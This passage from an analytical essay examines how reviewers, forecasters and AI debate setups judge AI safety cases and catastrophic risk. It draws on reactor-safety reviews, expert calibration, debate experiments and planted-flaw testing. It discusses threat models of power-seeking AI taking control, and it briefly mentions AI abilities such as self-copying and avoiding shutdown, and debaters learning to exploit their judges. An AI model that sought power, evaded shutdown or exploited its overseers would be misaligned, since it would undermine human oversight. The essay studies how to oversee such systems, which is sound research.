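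The discussion is partly meant to clear up misunderstandings. In the pilot, one expert's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75 to 30 percent after the discussion, probably because that expert had read the question differently. But the schedule allowed only 15 minutes per task, including five for discussion. A reviewer who reads that the researchers followed a recognized protocol would still need to ask how long they spent on it.

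Both studies gave every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who perform better. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) credits his 1991 work with formalizing this kind of weighting and describes structured elicitation as standard in high-stakes fields.

In Cooke's model, the experts answer extra questions to which the researchers know the answers but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values. She should think that the truth has a 5 percent chance of being below the first, a 50 percent chance of being below the second and a 95 percent chance of being below the third. These values create four bands, into which the truth should fall with probabilities p of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. If s is the share of true answers that actually fell into each band, the mismatch over n questions is:

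2n × Σ s ln(s/p)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. With enough questions, the researchers can calculate it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two experts answer ten such questions. For the first, one true answer falls below her range, one falls above it, and the other eight are split evenly around her middle value. Her mismatch is 0.9, and her calibration score is 0.83. For the second, three true answers fall below his range, three fall above it, and four fall inside it. His mismatch is 15, and his calibration score is 0.002.

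An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. For each question it is Σ p ln(p/r), where r is the share of the whole plausible range that each band covers. If the answer could be anything from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the average information score, or zero if calibration falls below a chosen cutoff. If the two experts in the earlier example were equally informative, the first would get more than 99 percent of the weight.

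SaferAI's researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group average, as they should if they doubt their outlying views. The correlation varied between experts from 0.08 to 0.8. The researchers used no questions with known answers, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this check does not test accuracy, since the whole group might be wrong.

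### Whether skill carries over

Cooke's model scores experts on questions with known answers, but skill on those questions may not carry over to unprecedented events. Someone who can estimate last year's ransomware payments may have no special insight into how an AI model more capable than any today would behave. Ten such questions can show that an expert's ranges are too narrow, but almost nothing about whether she can tell a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, a reviewer could rule out the higher figure only after collecting about 3,000 events that she had rated at one in 10,000 and finding that none had happened.

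This objection is right about the top-level probability of a catastrophe, but it is weaker for many of the steps, because some are ordinary. Criminals already break into networks and collect ransoms, so researchers can write relevant test questions about those steps, such as how often hired attackers got into companies in a recent exercise.

The test is also more informative when an expert fails it. If her 90 percent ranges miss the truth on six of ten familiar questions, she has given no reason to trust her ranges on unfamiliar ones. Passing shows only that she is not overconfident about things she knows. Weighting experts equally avoids having to choose test questions, but it assumes that they are equally reliable, and there is no evidence for that either. It would be reasonable to weight experts by their test performance for the familiar steps, and to give wide bounds for the unfamiliar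 ones while acknowledging that no one has shown skill at them.

### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report called *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He split the possibility of a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic position (65 percent).
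2. People have strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65 percent).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40 percent).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

The product is about 5 percent.

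Open Philanthropy asked for outside reviews. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* links to comments from 12 reviewers, including philosophers and AI researchers, and to some of Carlsmith's replies. Two reviewers remained anonymous, and an economist who also wrote a review declined to make it public. The reviewers' own estimates ranged from 0.00002 percent (one in five million), from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77 percent, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. The arithmetic average of these two estimates is 39 percent and the geometric average is 0.04 percent, so any summary figure for the group depends heavily on the type of average used.

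Some reviewers challenged the structure of the argument. Soares objected that Carlsmith treated catastrophe as requiring many conditions to hold together, when it might be more natural to see many separate ways to reach it. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, similarly thought that asking how humanity reaches a safe state would lead people to higher risk estimates than asking how a catastrophe happens. Suppose reaching safety takes five achievements, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before it. The chance of all five is 33 percent, which leaves a 67 percent risk, even though none of the five probabilities looks pessimistic. Likewise, none of Carlsmith's six looks especially optimistic. A reviewer can therefore ask experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe and the chance of safety separately, each from its own set of steps. If the two don't add up to 100 percent, at least one set of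 probabilities is wrong.

The reviews were a good test of whether challenge exposes hidden assumptions, since a reader can see which premises each reviewer rejected and why. They were a poor test of whether it produces a reliable number, because the reviewers did not converge. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent, but it is unclear how much the reviews influenced him. Open Philanthropy had also chosen the reviewers, so the spread of their estimates is weak evidence of what other experts would think.

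### The Lewis review of reactor safety

An older case shows more of what challenge can do, because a regulator acted on the review and a serious accident followed soon afterwards. In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, known as WASH-1400, led by Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. His team set out to estimate how often a reactor core would melt and how many people would be harmed. No core had ever melted in a commercial reactor, so they used event trees, which trace what might follow from an initial failure, and fault trees, which work backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Some of the probabilities came from data on components and others from engineers' judgment.

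The NRC said in a press release that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one-in-five-billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident. Critics attacked the calculations, and Representative Morris Udall complained that the report gave a misleading impression of certainty. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the report. The group, which included past critics and defenders of the study, spent a year on the review.

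Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the study understated its uncertainty. The study reported its results as accurate to within a factor of five, a margin the reviewers thought too small.

The reviewers' best example concerns control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they move into the core. The study needed the probability that three neighboring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred has a common cause that disables all three, the chance is one in a million. Rasmussen's team used the geometric average of these two figures, one in a billion. The arithmetic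 average is about one in two million, or 500 times higher. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They also thought the one-in-a-trillion figure was absurd, because it ignored common-cause failures.

The reviewers had better evidence from a near miss, which let them check the experts' calculation even though no accident had happened. A test at a German reactor had found its emergency shutdown system out of order, one such failure in 659 reactor-years of experience. If such a fault lasts two weeks on average before a monthly test reveals it, the chance that the system is out of order when needed is about six in 100,000, four to five times the study's estimate.

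Much of their other criticism would apply to an AI risk model. Rasmussen's team had analyzed two reactors in detail and extended the results to 100 without estimating the added uncertainty. The reviewers doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed little to the risk. They could not follow many calculations from beginning to end, and they thought the original peer review had been inadequate. They also said that no such model can be complete, so its developers have to show that the risk they left out is small.

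Still, the reviewers accepted expert judgment in principle. They pointed out that racetrack odds are subjective probabilities and are remarkably accurate, because the people who set them have long experience. They worried about events nobody had experienced, such as the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel. This concern is close to the objection to Cooke's model, and their answer was similar. They would use judgment where people have relevant experience and give bounds elsewhere. They recommended that the NRC use fault trees and event trees more widely. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience.

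*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* disputes the criticism of the study's numbers. It compares the review with earlier work done for the power industry's research institute, and argues that the study was probably too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

The NRC responded on January 18, 1979. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress that it accepted the findings, withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send the review to everyone known to have received the study, and to check which past decisions had relied on the numbers. Staff could still use the study to compare designs or accident sequences, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. The response may have gone further than the reviewers wanted, since they had asked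 for more use of the method. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) quotes Tom Murley, later a senior official there, who recalled that the decision had "a chilling effect".

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water, but the control panel showed it as closed. The operators misread the situation and turned off pumps they needed. In the study's terms, this was a small loss-of-coolant accident made worse by human error. Rasmussen's team had identified both as important when most safety work concerned large pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. They had doubted the study's total but trusted its ranking of the dangers, which the accident supported.

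The study had not listed the exact sequence. According to the NRC's history of the study, the analysis of a similar reactor with a different design included no case in which operators turned off the pumps because they misread an instrument. The reviewers' warning about completeness was also right, although the study had correctly predicted that the containment building would largely hold.

The accident is weaker evidence about the total chance of a core melt, which the study had put at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance of at least one core melt in 659 reactor-years is 3 percent. At five times that rate, the upper end of the study's range, it is 15 percent. One accident is therefore slight evidence that the estimate was too low. Robert Budnitz, one of the reviewers, said about 40 years later that the study's frequencies were "more or less right". A 1990 NRC study,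 with 15 more years of data, reached similar results and found the plants somewhat safer, though by then they had changed in response to the accident. So the estimate may have been roughly correct, even though the reviewers were right that Rasmussen's team had not justified its precision.

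## Does adversarial review improve judgment without feedback?

The Lewis reviewers trusted experts on familiar events, but not on events that nobody had experienced. Psychologists who study expertise take a similar view. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying the failures of professional intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuition works. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* together in 2009, but they agreed that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions. Their environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and they must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, which usually takes practice and good feedback.

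Nurses in a neonatal ward can sometimes tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before the blood tests turn positive. Such infections have early signs, and the nurses have learned which of the many babies they saw became ill. Experts who make long-term political forecasts have done no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible.

A reviewer of catastrophic risk lacks feedback. If she wrongly approves a safety case, the next year will probably still pass without a catastrophe, and she may conclude that she judged well. Kahneman and Klein mention an early 20th-century physician who often had a feeling that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them himself and learned to trust a worthless intuition.

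Still, the reviewer may be good at part of her job. Auditors, for instance, are better at judging accounts receivable than signs of fraud. Someone who reviews AI systems may have learned to recognize a badly designed test, because other people rerun tests and find the problems, but she may have learned nothing about the overall chance of catastrophe. She can't rely on her own confidence to tell which of her judgments to trust. Kahneman and Klein report that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, so flimsy, redundant evidence can make people overconfident. Google DeepMind's 11 overlapping tests of situational awareness could easily have that effect.

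Adversarial review might make up for some of the missing feedback. It could lead people to raise more objections, make their judgments more accurate, or change how confident they are. Studies often measure one of these effects and readers then assume the others, even though a review can produce 20 objections that are all mistaken, or leave everyone more confident in a wrong answer.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

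Management researchers have compared two ways of making a group argue. In devil's advocacy, some members criticize a proposed plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, they also build a rival plan on opposing assumptions, and the group debates both. For example, if a company wants to build a factory because it expects demand to grow, a devil's advocate would question that forecast. Under dialectical inquiry, someone would also have to plan for demand falling.

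Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, had groups of business students analyze a case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or ordinary consensus. The first two methods both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily, and were more willing to work together again.

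*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with rising middle managers. Those who used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy re-examined their assumptions more and made better decisions than those who sought consensus, but again they accepted the decisions less. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared groups with their own members working alone. Groups that used either method of structured conflict did significantly better than their average member, while consensus groups did not.

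Other experiments compared the methods with an "expert approach", in which people receive one expert's recommendation and nobody argues against it. Schwenk (1990) pooled these experiments in a meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, and found clearer support for devil's advocacy than for dialectical inquiry. Valacich and Schwenk later summarized the evidence more favorably in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, writing that past research had shown that both techniques improve group performance over the expert approach.

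These results support using a devil's advocate, but they are weak evidence that it improves accuracy. A business case usually has no correct answer, so raters judged the quality of the assumptions and recommendations. A rater may prefer a recommendation because it mentions more risks, even if a simpler plan would have made more money. The lower acceptance is also a concern, because effective challenge requires somebody to act on the objections, and a manager who resents the devil's advocate may approve the release despite them.

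Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether it matters that a devil's advocate may not believe the objections in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*. Groups discussed a case while one person argued for a minority position, either as a real dissenter or in a devil's advocate role that the others knew was assigned. The study tested three versions of the role, including one in which the devil's advocate argued for what they actually believed. Real dissent led the others to think of more and better solutions than any of the three. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more support for the view they already held.

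Again, the researchers measured the ideas people produced, not whether they were true. Still, the result suggests a problem for a company that asks employees to spend an afternoon attacking its safety case. Colleagues know the objections may not be sincere and can dismiss them as part of the exercise. The company could instead look for reviewers who already doubt the case, though they may also raise more false alarms.

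### Judging people by how they reached a conclusion

Process accountability means people have to justify how they reached a judgment. Outcome accountability means others evaluate them by whether the judgment turned out to be right. Only process accountability is available for the top-level claim that an AI model will not cause a catastrophe.

Early laboratory results favored holding people accountable for their procedure. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, asked people for probabilities on questions with known answers. People who had to justify their procedure gave better-calibrated probabilities. For example, answers they called 70 percent likely were correct closer to 70 percent of the time. Accountability for outcomes mostly made judgments noisier. This may be because someone judged on the result of a single short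 task has reason to worry about it but no way to learn how to do better.

*Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a much larger experiment that gave people time to learn. It randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be accountable for their process, their outcomes, both, or neither. The accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others. Those accountable for outcomes did better than those accountable for process, and their lead grew over time. But forecasters accountable for process shared their knowledge more effectively, which made people who read their explanations more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for process.

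This is perhaps the best experimental evidence on what reviewers lose without outcome data. Process accountability was better than no accountability but worse than outcome accountability. The experiment probably understates the loss. Its questions resolved within months, so even forecasters judged only on process could learn from the news whether they had been right, which a reviewer of catastrophic risk can't do.

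Process accountability also depends on choosing a process that works. Many intelligence analysts learn a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA to counter the habit of looking only for evidence that supports a favorite theory. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, marks whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis, and favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

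In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave a probability task with a known answer to analysts who had just learned the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses and to colleagues from the same cohort who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied how 50 analysts worked and found that those trained in the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence on whether the method reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent.

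The table can also mislead an analyst. Suppose a piece of evidence would turn up 90 percent of the time if hypothesis A were true and 9 percent of the time if B were true. That evidence should multiply the odds of A over B by ten, but an analyst who marks it as consistent with both hypotheses loses that information. A reviewer who fills in a similar table for a safety case would look thorough while making the same mistake.

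Mandel and colleagues cut the average error in analysts' probabilities by 61 percent with two arithmetic steps. They first adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly. For example, if an analyst gives three exclusive hypotheses 50, 40 and 30 percent, dividing each by the total of 120 percent gives about 42, 33 and 25 percent. They then averaged the adjusted probabilities across analysts. Averaging removes errors that differ between people but not a mistake that all of them share.

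### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The experiment closest to a review of catastrophic risk was a 2022 forecasting tournament on questions with no known answers. Specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with unusually good forecasting records, estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's mind. The specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run.

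Some of the same researchers followed up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants in two groups of 11. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group were all specialists, recruited through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, participants in both groups read background material, argued online and in video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

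At the start of the project, the median skeptic gave a 0.10 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25 percent. At the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the skeptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Many participants said the project's arguments were not why their estimates changed.

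Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so poor communication probably doesn't explain their disagreement. They also made similar forecasts on some important questions. Both expected AI to outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the skeptics and 88 percent for the concerned group. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40 percent.

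The concerned group and the skeptics disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. These disagreements arose because the skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the example of species that disappeared after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

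The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the researchers expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, so most of the disagreement would remain even after seven years of evidence.

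One commenter on the Institute's summary argued that if a complicated argument cannot persuade people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. The commenter has a point, because most long arguments about the future turn out to be wrong. But superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved fairly soon. By Kahneman and Klein's test, they have shown skill at those questions, but neither they nor the specialists have shown skill at forecasts for 2100.

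Like the reviews of Carlsmith's report, the collaboration shows where people disagree, and it also shows what evidence each side would accept. But even if the groups had agreed on 5 percent, nobody could have known whether their estimates had become more accurate.

This much disagreement may be unusual even for opponents who agree to work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such collaborations. About 34 percent reported that beliefs had changed, 24 percent that they had not, and 41 percent that it was complicated. Unlike the participants in the AI project, who could only wait, those scholars could usually run an experiment to test their theories.

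### Debates between AI systems

Researchers can run many more experiments when AI models do the arguing. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers while a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides which is right. They hoped lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

Whether debate helped in early studies depended on what the judge could see. In experiments by Parrish and colleagues in 2022, one or two rounds of argument did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In later studies, the debaters had the full text, but the judge could read only the passages they quoted. In Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges who saw a debate answered 88 percent of questions correctly, compared with 60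 percent for people who had neither the text nor a debate. But when Kenton and colleagues tested debate that year on tasks without hidden text, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier gain therefore came from showing the judge hidden evidence, which is helpful but different from improving how the judge weighs evidence.

The usual comparison also favors debate. It sets debate against "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the experimenters assign it the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges do worse with consultancy than with debate. But a real developer usually believes its own safety case, so a fairer comparison lets the single model defend the answer it prefers.

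*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares a weaker model's judgments of a stronger model's solutions with and without a critic. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. The stronger model proposed and defended a solution, the critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairs of models tested, and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

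Pairs of critic and judge succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one failed pair, researchers examined a set of correct verdicts and found that the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of them without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one, because it tended to summarize the disagreement instead of resolving it. A manager who receives a critical review can fail in the same way, by reporting that experts disagree without working out who is right.

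When debate helped, it reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often they rejected correct ones. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. On the programming problems, having a second model defend its own solution did not close the gap either. A company with limited time might therefore do better to get one independent critique and have someone check it than to hold a long debate. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and that they have not tested tasks whose answers nobody can verify.

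Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied questions closer to ordinary disagreement. They recruited 507 people online and asked them about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic airliners and "mirror life" (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending a true statement and the other a false one.

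Among people who judged a debate alone, the share with the right answer rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. The debate result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so a debate that only made everyone guess again would have raised the share to about 50 percent. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and in a group that size, guessing alone could produce a final score of 57.6 percent.

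Combining several people's answers by vote gave better results. Group accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it, or from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion did not improve accuracy. Groups that talked among themselves after reading the debate scored 63.0 percent before the conversation and 62.2 percent after it. A review team could therefore collect its members' verdicts before they meet, much as the reviewers of the Google DeepMind safety case first wrote down their doubts separately.

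AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. With no false belief planted in its instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the fall was not statistically significant. One small open model, Gemma-3-4B, dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Other work is more favorable to debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used disputed claims about COVID-19, human judges were right 70.1 percent of the time, and AI judges with human-like personas did better. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) found that debate beat consultancy on questions about images, but that results worsened when one debater was much less accurate than the other.

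Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss a debate before deciding. When all the judges were copies of one model, those in the minority often switched to the majority's answer. In three-judge panels, a lone judge that started with the right answer abandoned it 25.8 percent of the time, while a lone judge that started with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7 percent of the time. Forcing the panel to agree reduced accuracy. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Several copies of one AI reviewer may therefore offer little more than a single copy, and may lead one another to drop a correct objection.

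Debate between AI systems could also become less reliable as the systems improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a study by Engels and colleagues that compared several ways for weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Debate did best, but the success rate of every method fell as the gap in ability grew. Carro and colleagues report that, in one 2026 experiment, training models through debate raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

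### Confidence is a separate result

More accurate judges are not necessarily better at knowing when they are right. Carro and colleagues tested whether confidence tracked accuracy by isolating the human judgments made with high confidence after a debate. Of all the judgments they pooled, 61.3 percent were correct. Of the 27.6 percent made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0 percent were correct. Confidence was therefore informative, but a quarter of the high-confidence judgments were still wrong.

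The results from the AI panels were less reassuring. Lone dissenters who started with a correct belief were more confident than those who started with a false one, but they gave in more often. Anyone who saw only the final verdict would not have known that a panelist had confidently and correctly objected. A review should therefore record who disagreed and why, even if the team eventually agrees.

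Researchers can test whether confidence predicts accuracy only when they know the correct answers. A team that becomes more confident after reviewing a safety case may have found good reasons, or its members may have heard the same argument several times. If nobody can check whether the conclusion is correct, the rise in confidence is not evidence that the review worked.

### From questions with answers to questions without them

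The experiments on accountability, intelligence analysis and AI debate could measure accuracy because the answers were known, but nobody knows the answer to the top-level question in a safety case. Whether a method that worked in the experiments will also work on that question depends on whether the reasons it worked still apply.

One of the Google DeepMind reviewers' objections was that a source the company had cited gave no minimum level of situational awareness. This objection meets Elasky and colleagues' two conditions, because the critic knows something the manager doesn't and the manager can check it by opening the source. The experiments therefore give good reason to expect that such an objection will improve her judgment. But if a critic says that the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, the manager has nothing to check, and nobody has shown that the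 critic is better than she is at estimating such chances.

The experiments were also easier than a safety review, and no choice of method can fix this. In most of the debates, the judge chose between two answers, one of which was right. In a safety review, the developer and the critic may both be wrong, for example because neither has thought of the real danger. A judge who correctly decides that the developer had the better argument could still approve a dangerous model.

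Even where the results carry over, the gains are modest. Suppose a judge is right 57.6 percent of the time, as in Carro and colleagues' debates, and is equally likely to err in either direction. Her verdict in favor of a claim should multiply its odds by 0.576/0.424, or about 1.4, which would move someone from even odds to 58 percent. At 75 percent accuracy, like that of the most confident judges, the odds would triple. That helps with a doubtful step in an argument, but it is far too little to establish that a risk is one in a million.

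A company can at least test whether its own reviewers do better than this on questions that resemble the real ones. It could give them an old safety case with a known mistake and compare those who work with a critic to those who work alone. As with Cooke's calibration questions for experts, the company would learn more if its reviewers failed than if they passed.

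## Measuring reviewers with planted flaws

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case listed 20 doubts about it, but nobody knows how many problems they missed. Software engineers have long had the same trouble, because they can't work out how many bugs are left from the number their testers find. Around 1970, some engineers suggested adding bugs on purpose. If the testers find four of ten planted bugs, they have probably found about 40 percent of the real ones too.

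Gerald Weinberg proposed planting bugs in programs to train and motivate programmers. He took the idea from an American air-defense system that showed radar operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert. Harlan Mills, at IBM, then used planted bugs to estimate how many real bugs remained.

### Estimating what a reviewer missed

Engineers call the method error seeding. Suppose someone plants S flaws in a document. A reviewer finds s of them, along with n natural flaws, which the authors made by accident. Her detection rate for planted flaws is s/S. If she finds natural flaws at the same rate, the total number of natural flaws is about:

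nS/s

For example, suppose a company plants ten flaws in a copy of its safety case, and the reviewer finds four of them and six natural flaws. The estimated number of natural flaws is 6 × 10/4 = 15, which would mean she missed nine.

This estimate is very rough. She found four of the ten planted flaws, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for her detection rate of about 12 to 74 percent. At 74 percent there would be about eight natural flaws, and at 12 percent about 49, so she may have missed anywhere from two to more than 40. If she had found 40 of 100 planted flaws, the interval would narrow to between 30 and 50 percent. But planting 100 flaws in one safety case would make it incoherent, so a useful test needs many documents.

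In an exercise in Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted bugs and 219 natural ones, which implies 300 natural bugs in all and 81 still in the program. The exercise comes with a warning that planting faults "involves the obvious risk of leaving them there", so a company should plant flaws only in a copy of its safety case.

The formula also assumes that planted and natural flaws are equally hard to find. If the reviewer in the first example finds natural flaws only half as often as planted ones, her six natural flaws imply a total of 30 instead of 15. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* examined this assumption with 17 programs written by different people to do the same job. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each version ran before it failed.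 Some planted errors were much harder to find than others, and so were some natural ones. Planters can therefore make flaws as hard to find as natural ones, but the two may not match on average.

### Comparing two reviewers

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The same calculation, known as capture-recapture, can estimate the number of real flaws without planting any. If two reviewers work separately and find a and b real flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is ab/m. Suppose one finds eight, the other finds six, and four are the same. The second reviewer found half of the flaws the first one found, so her six are probably about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 12. Together they have found ten, so about two are left.

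The calculation assumes that the reviewers' chances of finding a flaw are independent, and they usually aren't. Suppose a safety case has ten easy flaws, which each of two reviewers finds 80 percent of the time, and ten hard ones, which each finds 10 percent of the time. On average, each reviewer finds nine flaws, and 6.5 of those are found by both. The formula gives 81/6.5, or about 12.5 flaws, although there are really 20. The reviewers would think they had missed about one flaw when they had missed eight or nine. If reviewers have different specialties, their findings can overlap less than independence implies, which makes the estimate too high.

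Still, the method takes almost no extra work if reviewers write down their doubts before they talk to each other, as the six Google DeepMind reviewers did. Someone would first have to decide which doubts were justified, since two reviewers can easily share a mistaken objection. The estimate is best read as a warning, because when it is high, the real number of remaining flaws may well be even higher.

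### Journal referees

Medical researchers have tested journal referees with planted flaws since the 1990s. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. The researchers hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither step affected how many weaknesses the reviewers found. Banks and AI companies might use similar measures to make reviewers more objective or more careful, but this experiment gives no evidence that the measures help reviewers find more errors.

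Ten years later, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. They sent out three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or about 30 percent. Some reviewers took a short training course after the first paper, but it made little difference. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve how well reviewers find errors.

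The reviewers in Schroter and colleagues' trial noticed biased randomization most often and had particular trouble with errors about a study's context. Those who recommended rejecting a paper had usually found more errors. Over 60 percent of them spotted the biased randomization, compared with less than 40 percent of the others.

The reviewers also differed in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper. If all the reviewers had been equally good and found each error independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. Some reviewers were therefore more skilled than others or tried harder, which is a good reason to test them. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that, in several studies with planted errors, no reviewer found them all and some found none.

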